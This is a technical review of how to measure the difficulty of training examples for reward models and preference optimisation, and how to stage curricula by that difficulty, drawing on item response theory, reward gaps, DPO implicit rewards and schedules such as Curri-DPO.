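
For problems with a checkable answer, the record of who solved them is a better guide to difficulty than people's opinions. Competitions and practice websites hold such records for thousands of problems. Ranking problems from highest to lowest success rate is unreliable when stronger people attempt harder problems. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to ranking benchmark questions by how many language models fail them, because that number depends on how capable the models are.

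Item response theory, a method from exam research, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the problems together. In its simplest form, the probability that person $j$ solves problem $i$ is

$$P(\text{solved}) = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the person's ability and $b_i$ the problem's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a person and a problem as the two contestants. A person whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a 50% chance. Suppose half the people who try problem A solve it, and half of those who try problem B solve it, but beginners tried A and experts tried B.

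| Problem | Ability of those who tried it | Success rate | Difficulty $b$ | Chance for a person of ability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 50% | −1 | 73% |
| B | 2 | 50% | 2 | 12% |

The two problems have equal success rates, but B is far harder. Nobody knows people's abilities in advance, so the method estimates abilities and difficulties together from the full table of attempts. This works only if a chain of shared problems or shared people connects the beginners with the experts. Without that overlap, the data cannot show that the experts are better.

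Multiple-choice problems need one more term, because people can guess:

$$P(\text{solved}) = c_i + (1-c_i)\,\sigma(\theta_j - b_i).$$

With five options and $c_i = 0.2$, the person of ability 0 has a 30% chance of answering problem B correctly instead of 12%. Without the $c_i$ term, lucky guesses would make the problem seem easier than it is.

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, used such records to give every problem in six datasets a difficulty score between 0 and 1.

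| Part of the benchmark | Problems | Whose attempts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | School maths contests | People | Item response theory |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | People | Glicko-2 |
| Lichess | Chess puzzles | People | Glicko-2 |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | Language models | Item response theory |
| ARC | School science questions | Language models | Item response theory |
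| Winogrande | Commonsense reasoning | Language models | Item response theory |

Glicko-2, a rating system for competitive games, treats each attempt as a match between a person and a problem. It lets a person's rating change over time, which suits websites where users improve with practice. Item response theory assumes a fixed ability, which is reasonable for a single exam.

In the AMC part, a question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes has a difficulty score of 0.134. A question from a harder contest, about how many distinct integers a 16 × 16 table can hold if no row or column has more than four, scores 0.784. For some problems, the uncertainty is larger than the score itself. One beginner's programming task, for example, has a difficulty of 0.062 ± 0.122. Sorting problems by the third decimal place would therefore be meaningless, and it is safer to group them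 into broad blocks of difficulty.

Ding, Deng and colleagues compared the model-based difficulty scores with human judgments by asking people which of two problems was harder and taking the majority of five votes. The votes agreed with the scores on 94% of GSM8K pairs but only 74% of ARC pairs and 73% of Winogrande pairs, and many participants found ARC and Winogrande problems hard to rank. Whether people or models attempted the problems may matter in other ways too, since Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, could predict human-based scores from language models' internal states more accurately than model-based ones.

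Success rates are free where a website has already collected them and very expensive elsewhere, because each problem needs many attempts. They also skew toward problems with short answers. Ding, Deng and colleagues left out proof questions and questions with long answers, the ones for which developers most need a reward model because programs cannot easily check the results. Where success rates exist, they suit an outcome reward model, which learns from single solutions. For a preference pair, they measure how hard the prompt is but not how close the two answers are.

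Sun, Yu and colleagues have since published difficulty estimates for 25 benchmarks, using 12 language models of widely different ability on most of them. In ten of the benchmarks, problems were spread very unevenly across the difficulty scale. Cutting such data into four blocks of equal size will not give four equal steps in difficulty.

### Grades, levels, steps and lengths

Many datasets already include difficulty labels made for another purpose. The science questions in ARC have a school grade from 3 to 8. MATH has five levels, and APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, has introductory, interview and competition tiers. GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, has the average of two experts' difficulty ratings on a four-point scale. These labels require no extra annotation and can be used directly to divide the data into stages.

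*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* compares six such measures: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required (from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument), number of words in the question, number of characters in the answer, and number of reasoning steps. The cut-offs were partly a matter of judgement. In ARC, grades 3 to 5 were easy and grade 8 was hard. In GSM8K, questions with two or three steps were easy and those with six to eleven were hard. For the two length measures, the shortest 30% of the data was easy and the longest 30% was hard. Language models did worse on the hard part under every measure, so each captures something about difficulty. But the measures did not agree closely, so curricula built on different measures would have put many questions in different stages.

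Levels and tiers are coarse. MATH doesn't rank its thousands of level 5 problems, and its level 4 counting problems may not be harder than its level 3 geometry problems. Combining datasets makes difficulty even harder to compare. Ding, Deng and colleagues note that only a fraction of the problems in LiveCodeBench, which draws on several programming websites, have a rating from their source, and that ratings from different sources do not share a scale. One easy check, used in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), is to measure the rank correlation between a benchmark's labels and the average error rate of a group of models. A low correlation would suggest that the labels are a poor guide to difficulty for models, though it would not show whether the labels or the models are at fault.

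Step counts measure the length of a solution more than the insight it takes. A nine-step sum of shopping bills may be easier than a geometry problem solved with one clever line, and the count depends on how finely the solution's author divided it. Answer length is an even riskier signal for reward models. If a developer sorts pairs by answer length, the early stages contain only short answers, and the model may learn a preference about length that fails on the long answers later.

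Like success rates, all of these labels measure task difficulty and not comparison difficulty.

### Domains as stages

Some developers stage training by subject, for example chat, then reasoning, then maths and code. Published tests mostly train the answering model by reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers instead of a reward model. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) used maths, then code, then maths again, and found this slightly better than finishing all the maths first, though the limit on answer length also rose through the stages. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) started with maths, then mixed maths with science, code, logic and other subjects.

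Developers often put maths before code for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) explains that code tests wrongly pass or fail solutions more often than maths answer checks do, and that training was more stable when code came second. The gains were also modest. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), maths followed by code gave the best average on the main maths and code benchmarks but lowered the average on a broader set, and the developers chose maths alone.

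Published reward models trained in domain stages are hard to find. The nearest case is *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model to act as a judge. Its three stages trained the model to follow a written rubric, to ignore irrelevant features such as length and answer order, and to give the same verdict whether it scored answers singly or in pairs. The full 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human annotators on 76.8% of one test set, compared with 69.6% for the untrained base model. Removing any one stage lowered agreement to between 74.1% and 75.7%, so each stage added something. The team did not reorder the stages, so the experiment gives no evidence about sequence.

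Domain labels have no natural order from easy to hard. Maths includes both the cupcake question and the table of integers. Chat includes pairs that any reader can judge and pairs of good poems on which readers are unlikely ever to agree. In HelpSteer3, agreement after filtering was almost identical across subjects, with a kappa of 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, so code pairs were no harder for the annotators to compare than general ones. The science and code annotators were specialists, however, and the figures would probably differ with ordinary readers.

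A domain schedule therefore changes several things at once, including the subject, the source of the labels and the share of wrong labels. The model also has the least time to forget the last subject. If such a schedule beats a shuffled run, any of these could explain the gain, so a developer who wants to test difficulty should rank the pairs within each domain and keep the mixture of domains constant.

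### The Four Quadrants study

Curricula based on length or rare words assume that what makes text hard for people also makes it hard for models. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) tested this assumption in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, sorting difficulty signals by source and by whether they depend on the task.

| | Ignores the task | Depends on the task |
|---|---|---|
| From people | Length, word rarity, reading ease, depth of grammar, the age at which people learn the words | Disagreement between annotators |
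| From models | Perplexity, meaning how surprising a pretrained model finds the text | Loss, confidence in the right label, how much that confidence varies, and how often the model is right during training |

Their data came from SNLI, in which each item has two sentences and annotators decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They calculated each item's entropy from four annotators' labels. They then fine-tuned the older language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with ten random seeds each, and recorded their behaviour on 3,647 items at twelve points during training.

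Most text features were only weakly related to one another, apart from a few overlapping ones such as length and grammatical depth, which had a correlation of 0.71. None correlated meaningfully with annotator disagreement or the training measures. Linear and tree-based regressions on all the features together explained less than 5% of the variance in disagreement and less than 10% in any measure of difficulty for the models. Even at those limits, the correlation between predicted and actual values would be only about 0.22 and 0.32, respectively. Items the models learned easily and items on which their predictions wavered also had almost the same distributions of length, word rarity and the other features.

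Items that split the annotators did tend to be harder for the models, with higher loss, lower confidence and fewer correct answers during training. This supports disagreement as a difficulty signal, but some of the correlation is expected. When four people split evenly, the label is partly arbitrary, and no model can reliably predict an arbitrary label. The study can't distinguish items that are hard to learn from items with nothing definite to learn, so it doesn't show which items a curriculum should delay and which it should drop.

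The evidence also covers only one dataset of short sentences and three small models, and none of the items is a preference pair. The team trained no curricula, so its results address whether text features measure difficulty but not whether curricula based on them work. Other researchers have reported gains from such curricula. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage suggest that these gains come from the schedule, for instance from how it changes the data mixture over time. They regard annotator disagreement as the more meaningful signal but too expensive for routine use, and call for cheap estimates of task-specific difficulty that are available before training.

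## Difficulty signals from a model

A developer can also run a model over the data to rank it by difficulty. The ranking can use how clearly the model separates the two answers in a pair, how early in training it learns to separate them, or how well it answers the prompt itself. The first two signals measure comparison difficulty, and the third measures task difficulty. The compute they need is easiest to compare in passes, where one pass means running a model once over a prompt and one answer.

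### Reward gaps from an external model

The most direct signal comes from a reward model that someone else has trained. The developer scores both answers in every pair and sorts the pairs by reward gap, largest first. Lin and colleagues did this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, using the size of the gap without its sign:

$$|\Delta| = |r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)|.$$

In OpenAI's summarisation data, the external model's gap rose with the annotators' confidence ratings, in samples of 500 pairs at each of four confidence levels. On this data, at least, the gap can substitute for a human signal.

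Some preference datasets already include a rating for each answer. In UltraFeedback, language models rated the answers, and the higher-rated answer in each pair became the preferred one. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the difference between the two ratings as their difficulty signal, which requires no model passes. They trained DPO models on 5,000 pairs from each of three bands of rating difference. Training loss fell fastest on the band with the widest differences, so the ratings partly indicate which pairs a model learns easily. The signal separates hard pairs poorly, since about half of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs differ by less than one point.

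### The learner's own reward gap

Pairs that are easy for a 70-billion-parameter model may not be easy for the learner. The developer can instead compute the gap from the learner's own scores. The gap is positive when the learner gives the preferred response the higher score. Because these scores change during training, the developer can rerank the remaining pairs before each stage.

Suppose there are 80,000 pairs and four equal stages. The learner scores all 80,000 pairs before stage one, and the 20,000 with the largest gaps form that stage. It scores the remaining 60,000 before stage two and the remaining 40,000 before stage three. The last 20,000 need no ranking, because they all go into stage four. The total is 180,000 pair scorings, or 9/4 of the dataset. With $K$ equal stages, the multiple is

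$$\frac{(K-1)(K+2)}{2K},$$

which comes to 5.4 for ten stages. Lin and colleagues describe the cost of finer stages as growing exponentially, but by this count it grows roughly in line with the number of stages.

Re-ranking can still take less compute than using an external model. In the formula that Lin and colleagues use, scoring compute is proportional to model size, so an 8-billion-parameter learner that scores the data 9/4 times uses about a quarter as much as a 70-billion-parameter model that scores it once. With the same number of passes, a 32-billion-parameter learner uses about as much as the 70-billion-parameter model. The first ranking is the weakest because a new reward model's output layer starts with random weights, so the gaps between its scores mean little until it has trained for a while.

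Process reward models normally have no pairs to rank. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) create pairs by matching a correct and an incorrect next step that follow the same earlier steps. Existing human labels gave them about 26,000 pairs. They reached about 220,000 by also using a later step from the same solution as the wrong choice, since a step can be true and still come too early. They measure a pair's difficulty by subtracting the incorrect step's score from the correct step's, discard pairs in which the incorrect step scores higher, and divide the rest into four levels.

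### Accuracy on a pair or a group

A simpler signal records only whether the learner ranks a pair correctly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives the usual formula for a set $D$ of pairs:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{1}\,[\,r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\,].$$

The bracket is 1 for a correct ranking and 0 otherwise, so a single pair can have only two levels of difficulty, and a gap of 0.01 counts the same as a gap of 5. Accuracy is more useful for ranking groups of pairs, such as those from the same subject or source. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, which tends to grow during training.

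Ranking groups by accuracy is unreliable when the groups are small. At 70% accuracy on 500 pairs, the standard error is about two percentage points, so two such groups whose accuracies differ by three points may be equally hard. Group accuracy can also determine when to introduce harder examples. *AdaCuRL* (2025) trains a model to solve problems and adds harder ones based on the model's average accuracy on the current level.

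### The implicit reward gap in DPO

A developer without a reward model can use the implicit reward from DPO, which compares a trained policy $\pi$ with the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it started from. For a pair, the gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right].$$

Computing the DPO implicit reward gap takes four passes per pair, because the policy and the reference model must each process both answers. At the start of a DPO run, the two models are identical, so every gap is zero and an untrained learner cannot rank the pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) avoids this by using a finished DPO model and its starting checkpoint. Neither has to be the learner, and the developer can reuse the ranking for other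 learners.

Qi and colleagues tested how much the choice of scoring models matters. With each of three pairs of models, they picked the 10% of a 77,000-pair dataset with the lowest gaps and trained a reward model on it. The three reward models scored between 74.9 and 75.9 on RewardBench, compared with 71.9 for one trained on a random 10%. Qi and colleagues infer that different models rank difficulty similarly. The evidence is indirect, because quite different selections can produce equally good reward models.

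The implicit reward is a sum over the tokens of an answer, so a longer answer's reward can be further from zero in either direction. Length alone can therefore push a pair towards one end of the ranking. The pairs that Qi and colleagues selected did have longer answers than average. But dividing each reward by the answer's length lowered the RewardBench score from 75.9 to 74.2.

Qi and colleagues argue for choosing low-gap pairs because these have the strongest effect on the model in training, with a peak at a gap of zero. The peak is at zero only if negative gaps are excluded, because the effect keeps growing as the gap turns negative. Qi and colleagues exclude negative gaps from their argument as undesirable, but they rank pairs by signed gap, so they select the most negative ones first. Gao and colleagues take the opposite view of hard pairs and found that leaving them out improved DPO.

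### Learned step and validation loss

Instead of measuring a gap once, a developer can record when it becomes reliable. Gao and colleagues define the learned step of a pair as the earliest training step after which its implicit reward gap stays above a threshold:

$$\mathrm{LS} = \min\{\,t : \Delta_s > \delta \ \text{for all } s > t\,\}.$$

Gao and colleagues set the threshold $\delta$ to 0.4, at which the implicit reward model gives the recorded choice a probability of about 60%. A pair that crosses the threshold at step 50 and falls back at step 80 doesn't count as learned until it crosses again and stays above it. They compute the step at which a pair is learned only for pairs outside the training data, so it can't depend on when the model trained on a pair.

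They tested whether difficulty by this measure is a stable property of the data or varies from run to run. They followed 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback through 40 DPO runs, using four language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten different training subsets for each. The models learned the pairs in a consistent order across runs, even though the training data and random seeds differed. If the order had changed with every seed, a curriculum based on it would have been little better than a random ordering.

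Consistency across runs doesn't show why a pair is hard, because a wrong label, an unusual style or a second language would also delay learning in every run.

Computing learned steps for a whole dataset is impractical, because the developer has to score every pair after every update. Gao and colleagues therefore substitute validation loss, the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ of a DPO model on the half of the data it did not train on. They train a model on each half of three random splits, which gives six models, and average the three loss values for each pair. The average learned step and the average validation loss had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 for each of the four language models. Both averages cover many runs, and rankings from single runs would probably match less closely.

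For any one model, ranking pairs by loss gives the same difficulty order as ranking them by gap, because the loss always falls as the gap rises. Validation loss is measured on pairs the model hasn't trained on, so a large gap must come from what it learned elsewhere rather than from memorising the pair.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether signals that are easier to obtain could replace validation loss. They divided the pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by validation loss, then compared the groups' answer lengths, gaps from an external reward model and differences between GPT-4's ratings. The difficult group tended to have longer answers and larger negative gaps, but the groups overlapped so much that none of these measures predicted difficulty well. This doesn't conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that an external gap follows annotators' confidence, because the pairs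 people find hard to compare may not be the ones a particular model finds hard to learn. The comparison also uses validation loss as the standard, so it shows that the signals disagree but not which is better.

### Difficulty of a prompt from a model's answers

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, measure the difficulty of prompts instead of pairs. A language model writes $N$ answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the mean score

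$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x,y_j)$$

is the signal, with a low mean marking a hard prompt. On the 61,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, the distribution of means looked almost the same with 10 answers per prompt as with 20, so they settled on 10. A stable distribution does not guarantee that each prompt keeps its rank. They also cite a statistical test with a p-value below 0.05 as support, but in that test a low value is evidence that the two distributions differ. With so many prompts, even a trivial difference would produce a low value, so the test settles little.

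The difficulty ranking partly carried over from one model to another. Rankings from two language models had a correlation of about 0.68. The hardest quarter for each model contained roughly 15,000 prompts, and the two quarters shared more than 9,000, whereas random quarters would share about 3,800.

The measure's main weakness is that it compares raw scores across prompts, and Bradley–Terry training does not make those scores comparable. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that, in open DPO datasets, the average reward tended to rise with the labelled difficulty of the prompt, for both preferred and rejected answers. Unlike the answers in Xiao and colleagues' procedure, these did not come from a single learner. Still, sorting such datasets by mean reward would have placed many of the harder prompts in the easy stage.

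For problems with checkable answers, a developer can count successes and needs no reward model. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, had a 7-billion-parameter maths model attempt each problem $n = 128$ times and defined difficulty as

$$d = 100\left(1 - \frac{s}{n}\right),$$

where $s$ is the number of successes. They used the scores to train a problem-solving model, but the same calculation can rank solutions for an outcome reward model. The rating model has to be of middling ability. If it is too strong, it solves almost everything and most scores are close to 0, and if it is too weak, most are close to 100.

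The same limit affects the top of the ranking even with a well-chosen model. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 128 attempts 28% of the time, and the problem then gets the same score as one the model could never solve. The measure therefore can't rank the hardest maths and coding problems against one another.

Fewer attempts may be enough in the middle of the range. Shi and colleagues' estimates fell within five percentage points of the 128-attempt figure more than 90% of the time with 64 attempts, and about 80% of the time with 40. The 128-attempt figure is itself uncertain, with a standard error of 4.4 points for a problem the model solves half the time. *AdaCuRL* saves computation by roughly sorting problems using five answers each, then generating many more answers for a chosen subset. It then drops problems that the model almost always or almost never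 solves.

Shi and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate each problem's difficulty, which takes one short reply per problem. The ratings correlated with success rates at −0.32, so they explained only about a tenth of the variation in those rates.

### What the signals cost

The table shows the work each signal needs for 80,000 pairs, or for 80,000 prompts in the last two rows.

| Signal | Work |
|---|---|
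| Ratings already in the dataset | None |
| Gap from an external reward model | 160,000 passes, often by a large model |
| DPO implicit gap | 320,000 passes |
| Learner's own gap, re-ranked over four stages | 360,000 passes |
| Validation loss from six models | Training on 240,000 pairs, then 640,000 passes |
| Learned step over a run of 948 updates | About 150 million passes |
| Mean reward of 10 answers | Writing 800,000 answers, then 800,000 passes |
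| Success rate over 128 attempts | Writing and checking 10.2 million answers |

The table has no separate row for accuracy because it follows from gaps that the developer has already computed. Generating an answer one token at a time takes more compute than a pass, so the counts in the last two rows understate the compute required. Validation loss requires three times as much training as one DPO run on the full dataset. The learner's own gap is the only signal in the table that the developer recomputes during training, and the developer must repeat this work for every new reward model.

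### How the signals fail

A mislabeled pair looks hard by any signal that uses the label. Its validation loss is high, and its learned step comes late or never. In one example that Gao and colleagues give from the hard end of the ranking for a 7-billion-parameter model, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer only adds the punctuation, while the preferred answer goes on to describe the coastline at length. Pairs about 60% of the way up the ranking had correct labels and needed real skill, such as adding an 8-digit number to a 15-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino.

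To test whether wrong labels explained why the hardest pairs hurt performance, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance did not recover, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. But flipping corrects the wrong labels and makes the right ones wrong, so it improves the labels only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, the labels would be very noisy, but flipping them would raise the share of wrong labels to 70%.

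Confident mistakes by the model cause a different error. For example, a reward model that overvalues polished writing might give a score of 1 to a sound but clumsy proof and 4 to a fluent proof with a gap.

| Label | Signed gap | Place by signed gap | Place by absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (sound proof preferred) | −3 | Hardest | Easy |
| Wrong (flawed proof preferred) | 3 | Easy | Easy |

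When the model strongly prefers the worse response in a pair, the absolute gap makes the pair look easy, whatever the label. The signed gap ranks the pair as hard if the label is correct, but it can't distinguish the pair from a mislabelled one that the model judges correctly. If the annotator makes the same mistake as the model, the signed gap is large and positive, so the wrong label enters the first stage of training.

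Such mistakes are common in models that judge reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues report that one process reward model, Qwen-PRM-7B, recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. Their rule of discarding pairs with negative gaps removes mislabelled pairs, but it also removes correctly labelled pairs in which the model overrates a wrong step, the error they want training to correct.

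A ranking also goes out of date as the learner improves. A pair with a gap near zero at the start may be obvious after a thousand updates, but a fixed ranking would still leave it until the last stage. The consistent learning order suggests that the relative order of pairs changes less than their gaps do, but the point at which data becomes too hard depends on the learner. Xiao and colleagues compared training on the hardest quarter of prompts with training on an equal number of easier ones. After adjusting for answer length, a weaker 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 24.2% with the hard prompts and 29.5% with the easier ones. A stronger model of the same size had win rates of 34.3% and 34.8%. Rankings from a smaller model are also less useful. Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when 3-billion-parameter models ordered its training pairs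 than when it used its own ranking.

An external model also passes its biases on to the curriculum. The risk is greatest when one model supplies both the labels and the difficulty ranking. Pang and colleagues use rating differences, and the preferred answer is by definition the one with the higher rating, so the gap is never negative and can't reveal a wrong label. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), a method for training image generators, also uses one reward model for both. It leaves out pairs that the reward model ranks close together, to reduce the risk that the generator learns the reward model's biases. This removes only the uncertain judgements. A strong bias, such as a bias toward long answers, produces large gaps, which put the affected pairs in the first stage.

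## How staged schedules are built, and their results in direct preference optimisation

Ranking the data from easy to hard does not determine how long the learner trains on each part, or whether it returns to earlier parts. Developers make these choices in quite different ways, and several of their choices change how often the learner trains on each pair as well as the order. All the experiments in this section use DPO, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward models.

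### From a ranking to a schedule

Most schedules cut the ranked data into blocks, and developers usually find the number of blocks by trial. Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*, tried three, five and seven blocks for image generators and used five. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tried one, three, five and seven when training language models to refuse harmful requests, and kept three as the most stable across their models. More blocks follow the ranking more closely, which helps only as far as the ranking is accurate. Trying several settings also favours the curriculum over the shuffled run unless both get the same number of tries, as in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

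When a schedule moves to a new block, it can drop the old one or keep it. Keeping it makes the schedule cumulative, as Bengio and colleagues' definition requires. Croitoru and colleagues trained for 400 iterations on the easiest block, 400 on the easiest two, and so on, then used all five for the last 8,400 of 10,000 iterations. This means 84% of the run was ordinary training in random order. If the blocks were equal in size, a pair in the easiest block would receive about one and a half times as many updates as a pair in the hardest. A gain over shuffled training could therefore come from the extra weight on easy pairs as well as from showing them first.

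Croitoru and colleagues trained the curriculum and shuffled DPO for the same 10,000 iterations and averaged three runs of each method. The gains ranged from large to negligible. With one image generator, the curriculum raised a human preference score from 0.2990 to 0.3237, about twenty times the standard deviation between runs. With the same generator, a score for how well the picture matched the prompt rose from 0.7502 to 0.7548, about one standard deviation. The schedule also pruned pairs whose scores were too close.

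Croitoru and colleagues fixed the switching points in advance. The alternative is to switch when the learner reaches a set accuracy on the current block, as *AdaCuRL* does with a problem-solving model. This suits both fast and slow learners, but noisy preference labels make the threshold hard to set. If a fifth of a block's labels are wrong, a reward model that judges every pair correctly matches only 80% of the labels, so it would never reach a threshold of 85% on held-out pairs and would stay on that block. If the learner makes only one pass, switching early drops the pairs it hasn't reached from training, and the comparison with a shuffled run no longer uses the same data.

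The change of block can be sharp or gradual. Li and Zhang (2025), in *2D-Curri-DPO*, start each stage with batches that mix the previous block with the new one. Competence-based sampling, which comes from machine translation, replaces the sharp step with a pool of pairs that widens at every update. The share of the ranking open to the learner at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2},$$

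where $c_0$ is the share open at the start, 1% in Kumar, Smith and Yadav's runs. Half of the ranking is open after a quarter of the steps and 71% after half of them. The hardest tenth opens only in about the last fifth of training.

Staged DPO also requires choosing whether to update the reference model between stages. When the developer replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy, every implicit reward gap returns to zero and every pair's gradient weight returns to 0.5, including for pairs the policy had already learned. The penalty for moving away from the reference is then measured from this copy, so the policy can end up further from where it began. A separate reward model has no reference, so any gain from these resets cannot carry over to it.

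Kumar, Smith and Yadav's schedule, which they call Staged-Competence, combines blocks, a widening pool and reference updates:

1. Score every pair, sort the pairs from easiest to hardest, and cut the list into three equal blocks.
2. Copy the starting model and use the copy as the reference.
3. Take the easiest remaining block and rank its pairs from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest).
4. At each step $t$, draw a batch at random from the pairs in the block ranked at or below $c(t)$, and take one DPO step.
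5. When the block's steps run out, replace the reference with a copy of the current policy.
6. Return to step 3 until no block remains.

Step 4 changes more than the order. Ignoring the tiny $c_0$, a pair of rank $d$ enters the pool after a fraction $d^2$ of the steps. From then on, the learner draws it $1/c(t)$ times as often as it would from the whole block. Relative to the average pair, its total number of draws is therefore

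$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2(1-d).$$

In a stage as long as five passes through the block, the learner would draw the easiest pair about ten times, the middle pair five times, a pair at rank 0.9 once, and the hardest pair almost never. Every pair stays in the dataset, but the schedule comes close to removing the hardest pairs in each block from training.

### Curri-DPO

The first well-known staged schedule for DPO on language models is Curri-DPO, which Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*. They used prompts with four answers each, ranked by people or GPT-4 from best ($R_1$) to worst ($R_4$). Each prompt gave three pairs: $(R_1,R_4)$ for the easy stage, $(R_1,R_3)$ for the middle stage and $(R_1,R_2)$ for the hard stage. They trained on the stages in that order, shuffled the pairs within each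 stage, and updated the reference model after each one.

This ranking compares pairs only within a prompt. Suppose a judge gives one prompt's answers 9, 8.5, 8 and 7.5 and another's 10, 6, 4 and 1. The scores in the first prompt's easy pair then differ by 1.5, while those in the second prompt's hard pair differ by 4. The easy stage will therefore contain some pairs that are harder to judge than many in the last stage.

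Pattnaik and colleagues reported a score of 7.43 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, for a 7-billion-parameter model. On three other test sets its win rates were between 87% and 91%, with gains of up to 7.5% over standard DPO. Standard DPO uses one pair per prompt, so that comparison changes the amount of data, its order and the treatment of the reference model. Pooling all three pairs in random order removes the difference in data, but if the pooled run keeps its reference model fixed, it still differs from the curriculum in both order and reference updates. A fair test of ordering would update the reference model at the same points in both runs.

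*STAGE* (2026) adapts Curri-DPO, as a baseline for another method, in a way that needs little scoring. It uses the size of the model that wrote the rejected answer as a proxy for the reward gap. Every preferred answer comes from a 235-billion-parameter model, while the rejected answers come from models with 0.6 billion parameters in the first stage, 8 billion in the second and 30 billion in the third. The smallest model's answers are probably worse in fluency as well as in substance, so the first stage may mostly teach surface patterns.

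### Crossing prompt complexity with closeness

Li and Zhang objected that Curri-DPO measures difficulty only by how far apart the answers are in quality. In their example, a prompt to solve $2x+5=15$ and a prompt to prove Goldbach's conjecture might each yield a pair with an obvious winner, so the curriculum would rank both pairs as equally easy. They therefore measured the difficulty of the task separately from the difficulty of comparing the answers.

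The comparison signal is the absolute difference between an external judge's scores for the two answers. The prompt's complexity is the standard deviation in perplexity across ten answers. A reference model writes these answers, and a second, fixed language model computes their perplexities. This measure adapts an earlier definition of difficulty, under which an example is hard if a model's predictions or gradients vary a lot between slightly different training runs.

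The signal can misjudge how difficult a task is. A request for a poem can produce ten answers in very different styles without being hard. A difficult maths problem can produce ten fluent, wrong solutions with nearly the same perplexity, and would then count as simple.

The variance argument is easier to make exact for close pairs. If a share $p$ of people prefer answer A, the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to A's lead is $\sigma(\Delta)-1$ for a label that favours A and $\sigma(\Delta)$ for one that favours B. Its variance across labels is

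$$\mathrm{Var} = p(1-p).$$

If a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer response A, the gradient from one label, taken with respect to the reward gap, has variance $p(1-p)$. This is 0.248 for a pair with 55% agreement and 0.048 for one with 95%, so the close pair's gradient has about five times the variance. Its average push towards A is also weaker. At a gap of zero, that push is $p-0.5$, or 0.05 for the close pair and 0.45 for the clear one. It therefore takes about 420 labels on close pairs to point in the right direction as reliably as one label on a clear pair, so clear pairs should move an untrained model more steadily. The same arithmetic also supports pruning, or using larger batches in the later stages to average out some of the noise.

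Li and Zhang split each signal into three equal groups, which gives a grid of nine cells, and defined four paths through it. In the table, letters rank prompts from A (simplest) to C (most complex), and numbers rank pairs from 1 (clearest) to 3 (closest).

| Path | Order of the cells |
|---|---|
| Prompt complexity first | A1 → A2 → A3 → B1 → B2 → B3 → C1 → C2 → C3 |
| Closeness first | A1 → B1 → C1 → A2 → B2 → C2 → A3 → B3 → C3 |
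| Sum, ties to simpler prompts | A1 → A2 → B1 → A3 → B2 → C1 → B3 → C2 → C3 |
| Sum, ties to clearer pairs | A1 → B1 → A2 → C1 → B2 → A3 → C2 → B3 → C3 |

Li and Zhang suggest the first path when complex instructions or reasoning are the main obstacle, the second when labels are noisy, and the two sum-based paths for general use. The first path includes near-ties on simple prompts as early as the third cell and leaves clear pairs on the hardest prompts until the seventh. The second path puts those clear pairs third and all near-ties at the end, so it is the closest to an ordinary curriculum on reward gaps. The nine cells may differ in size, and if hard prompts tend to produce near-ties, the last cell will be among the largest.

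Curri-DPO replaces the reference model after every stage, whereas Li and Zhang replace it only once the policy has moved far enough from it, as measured by KL divergence.

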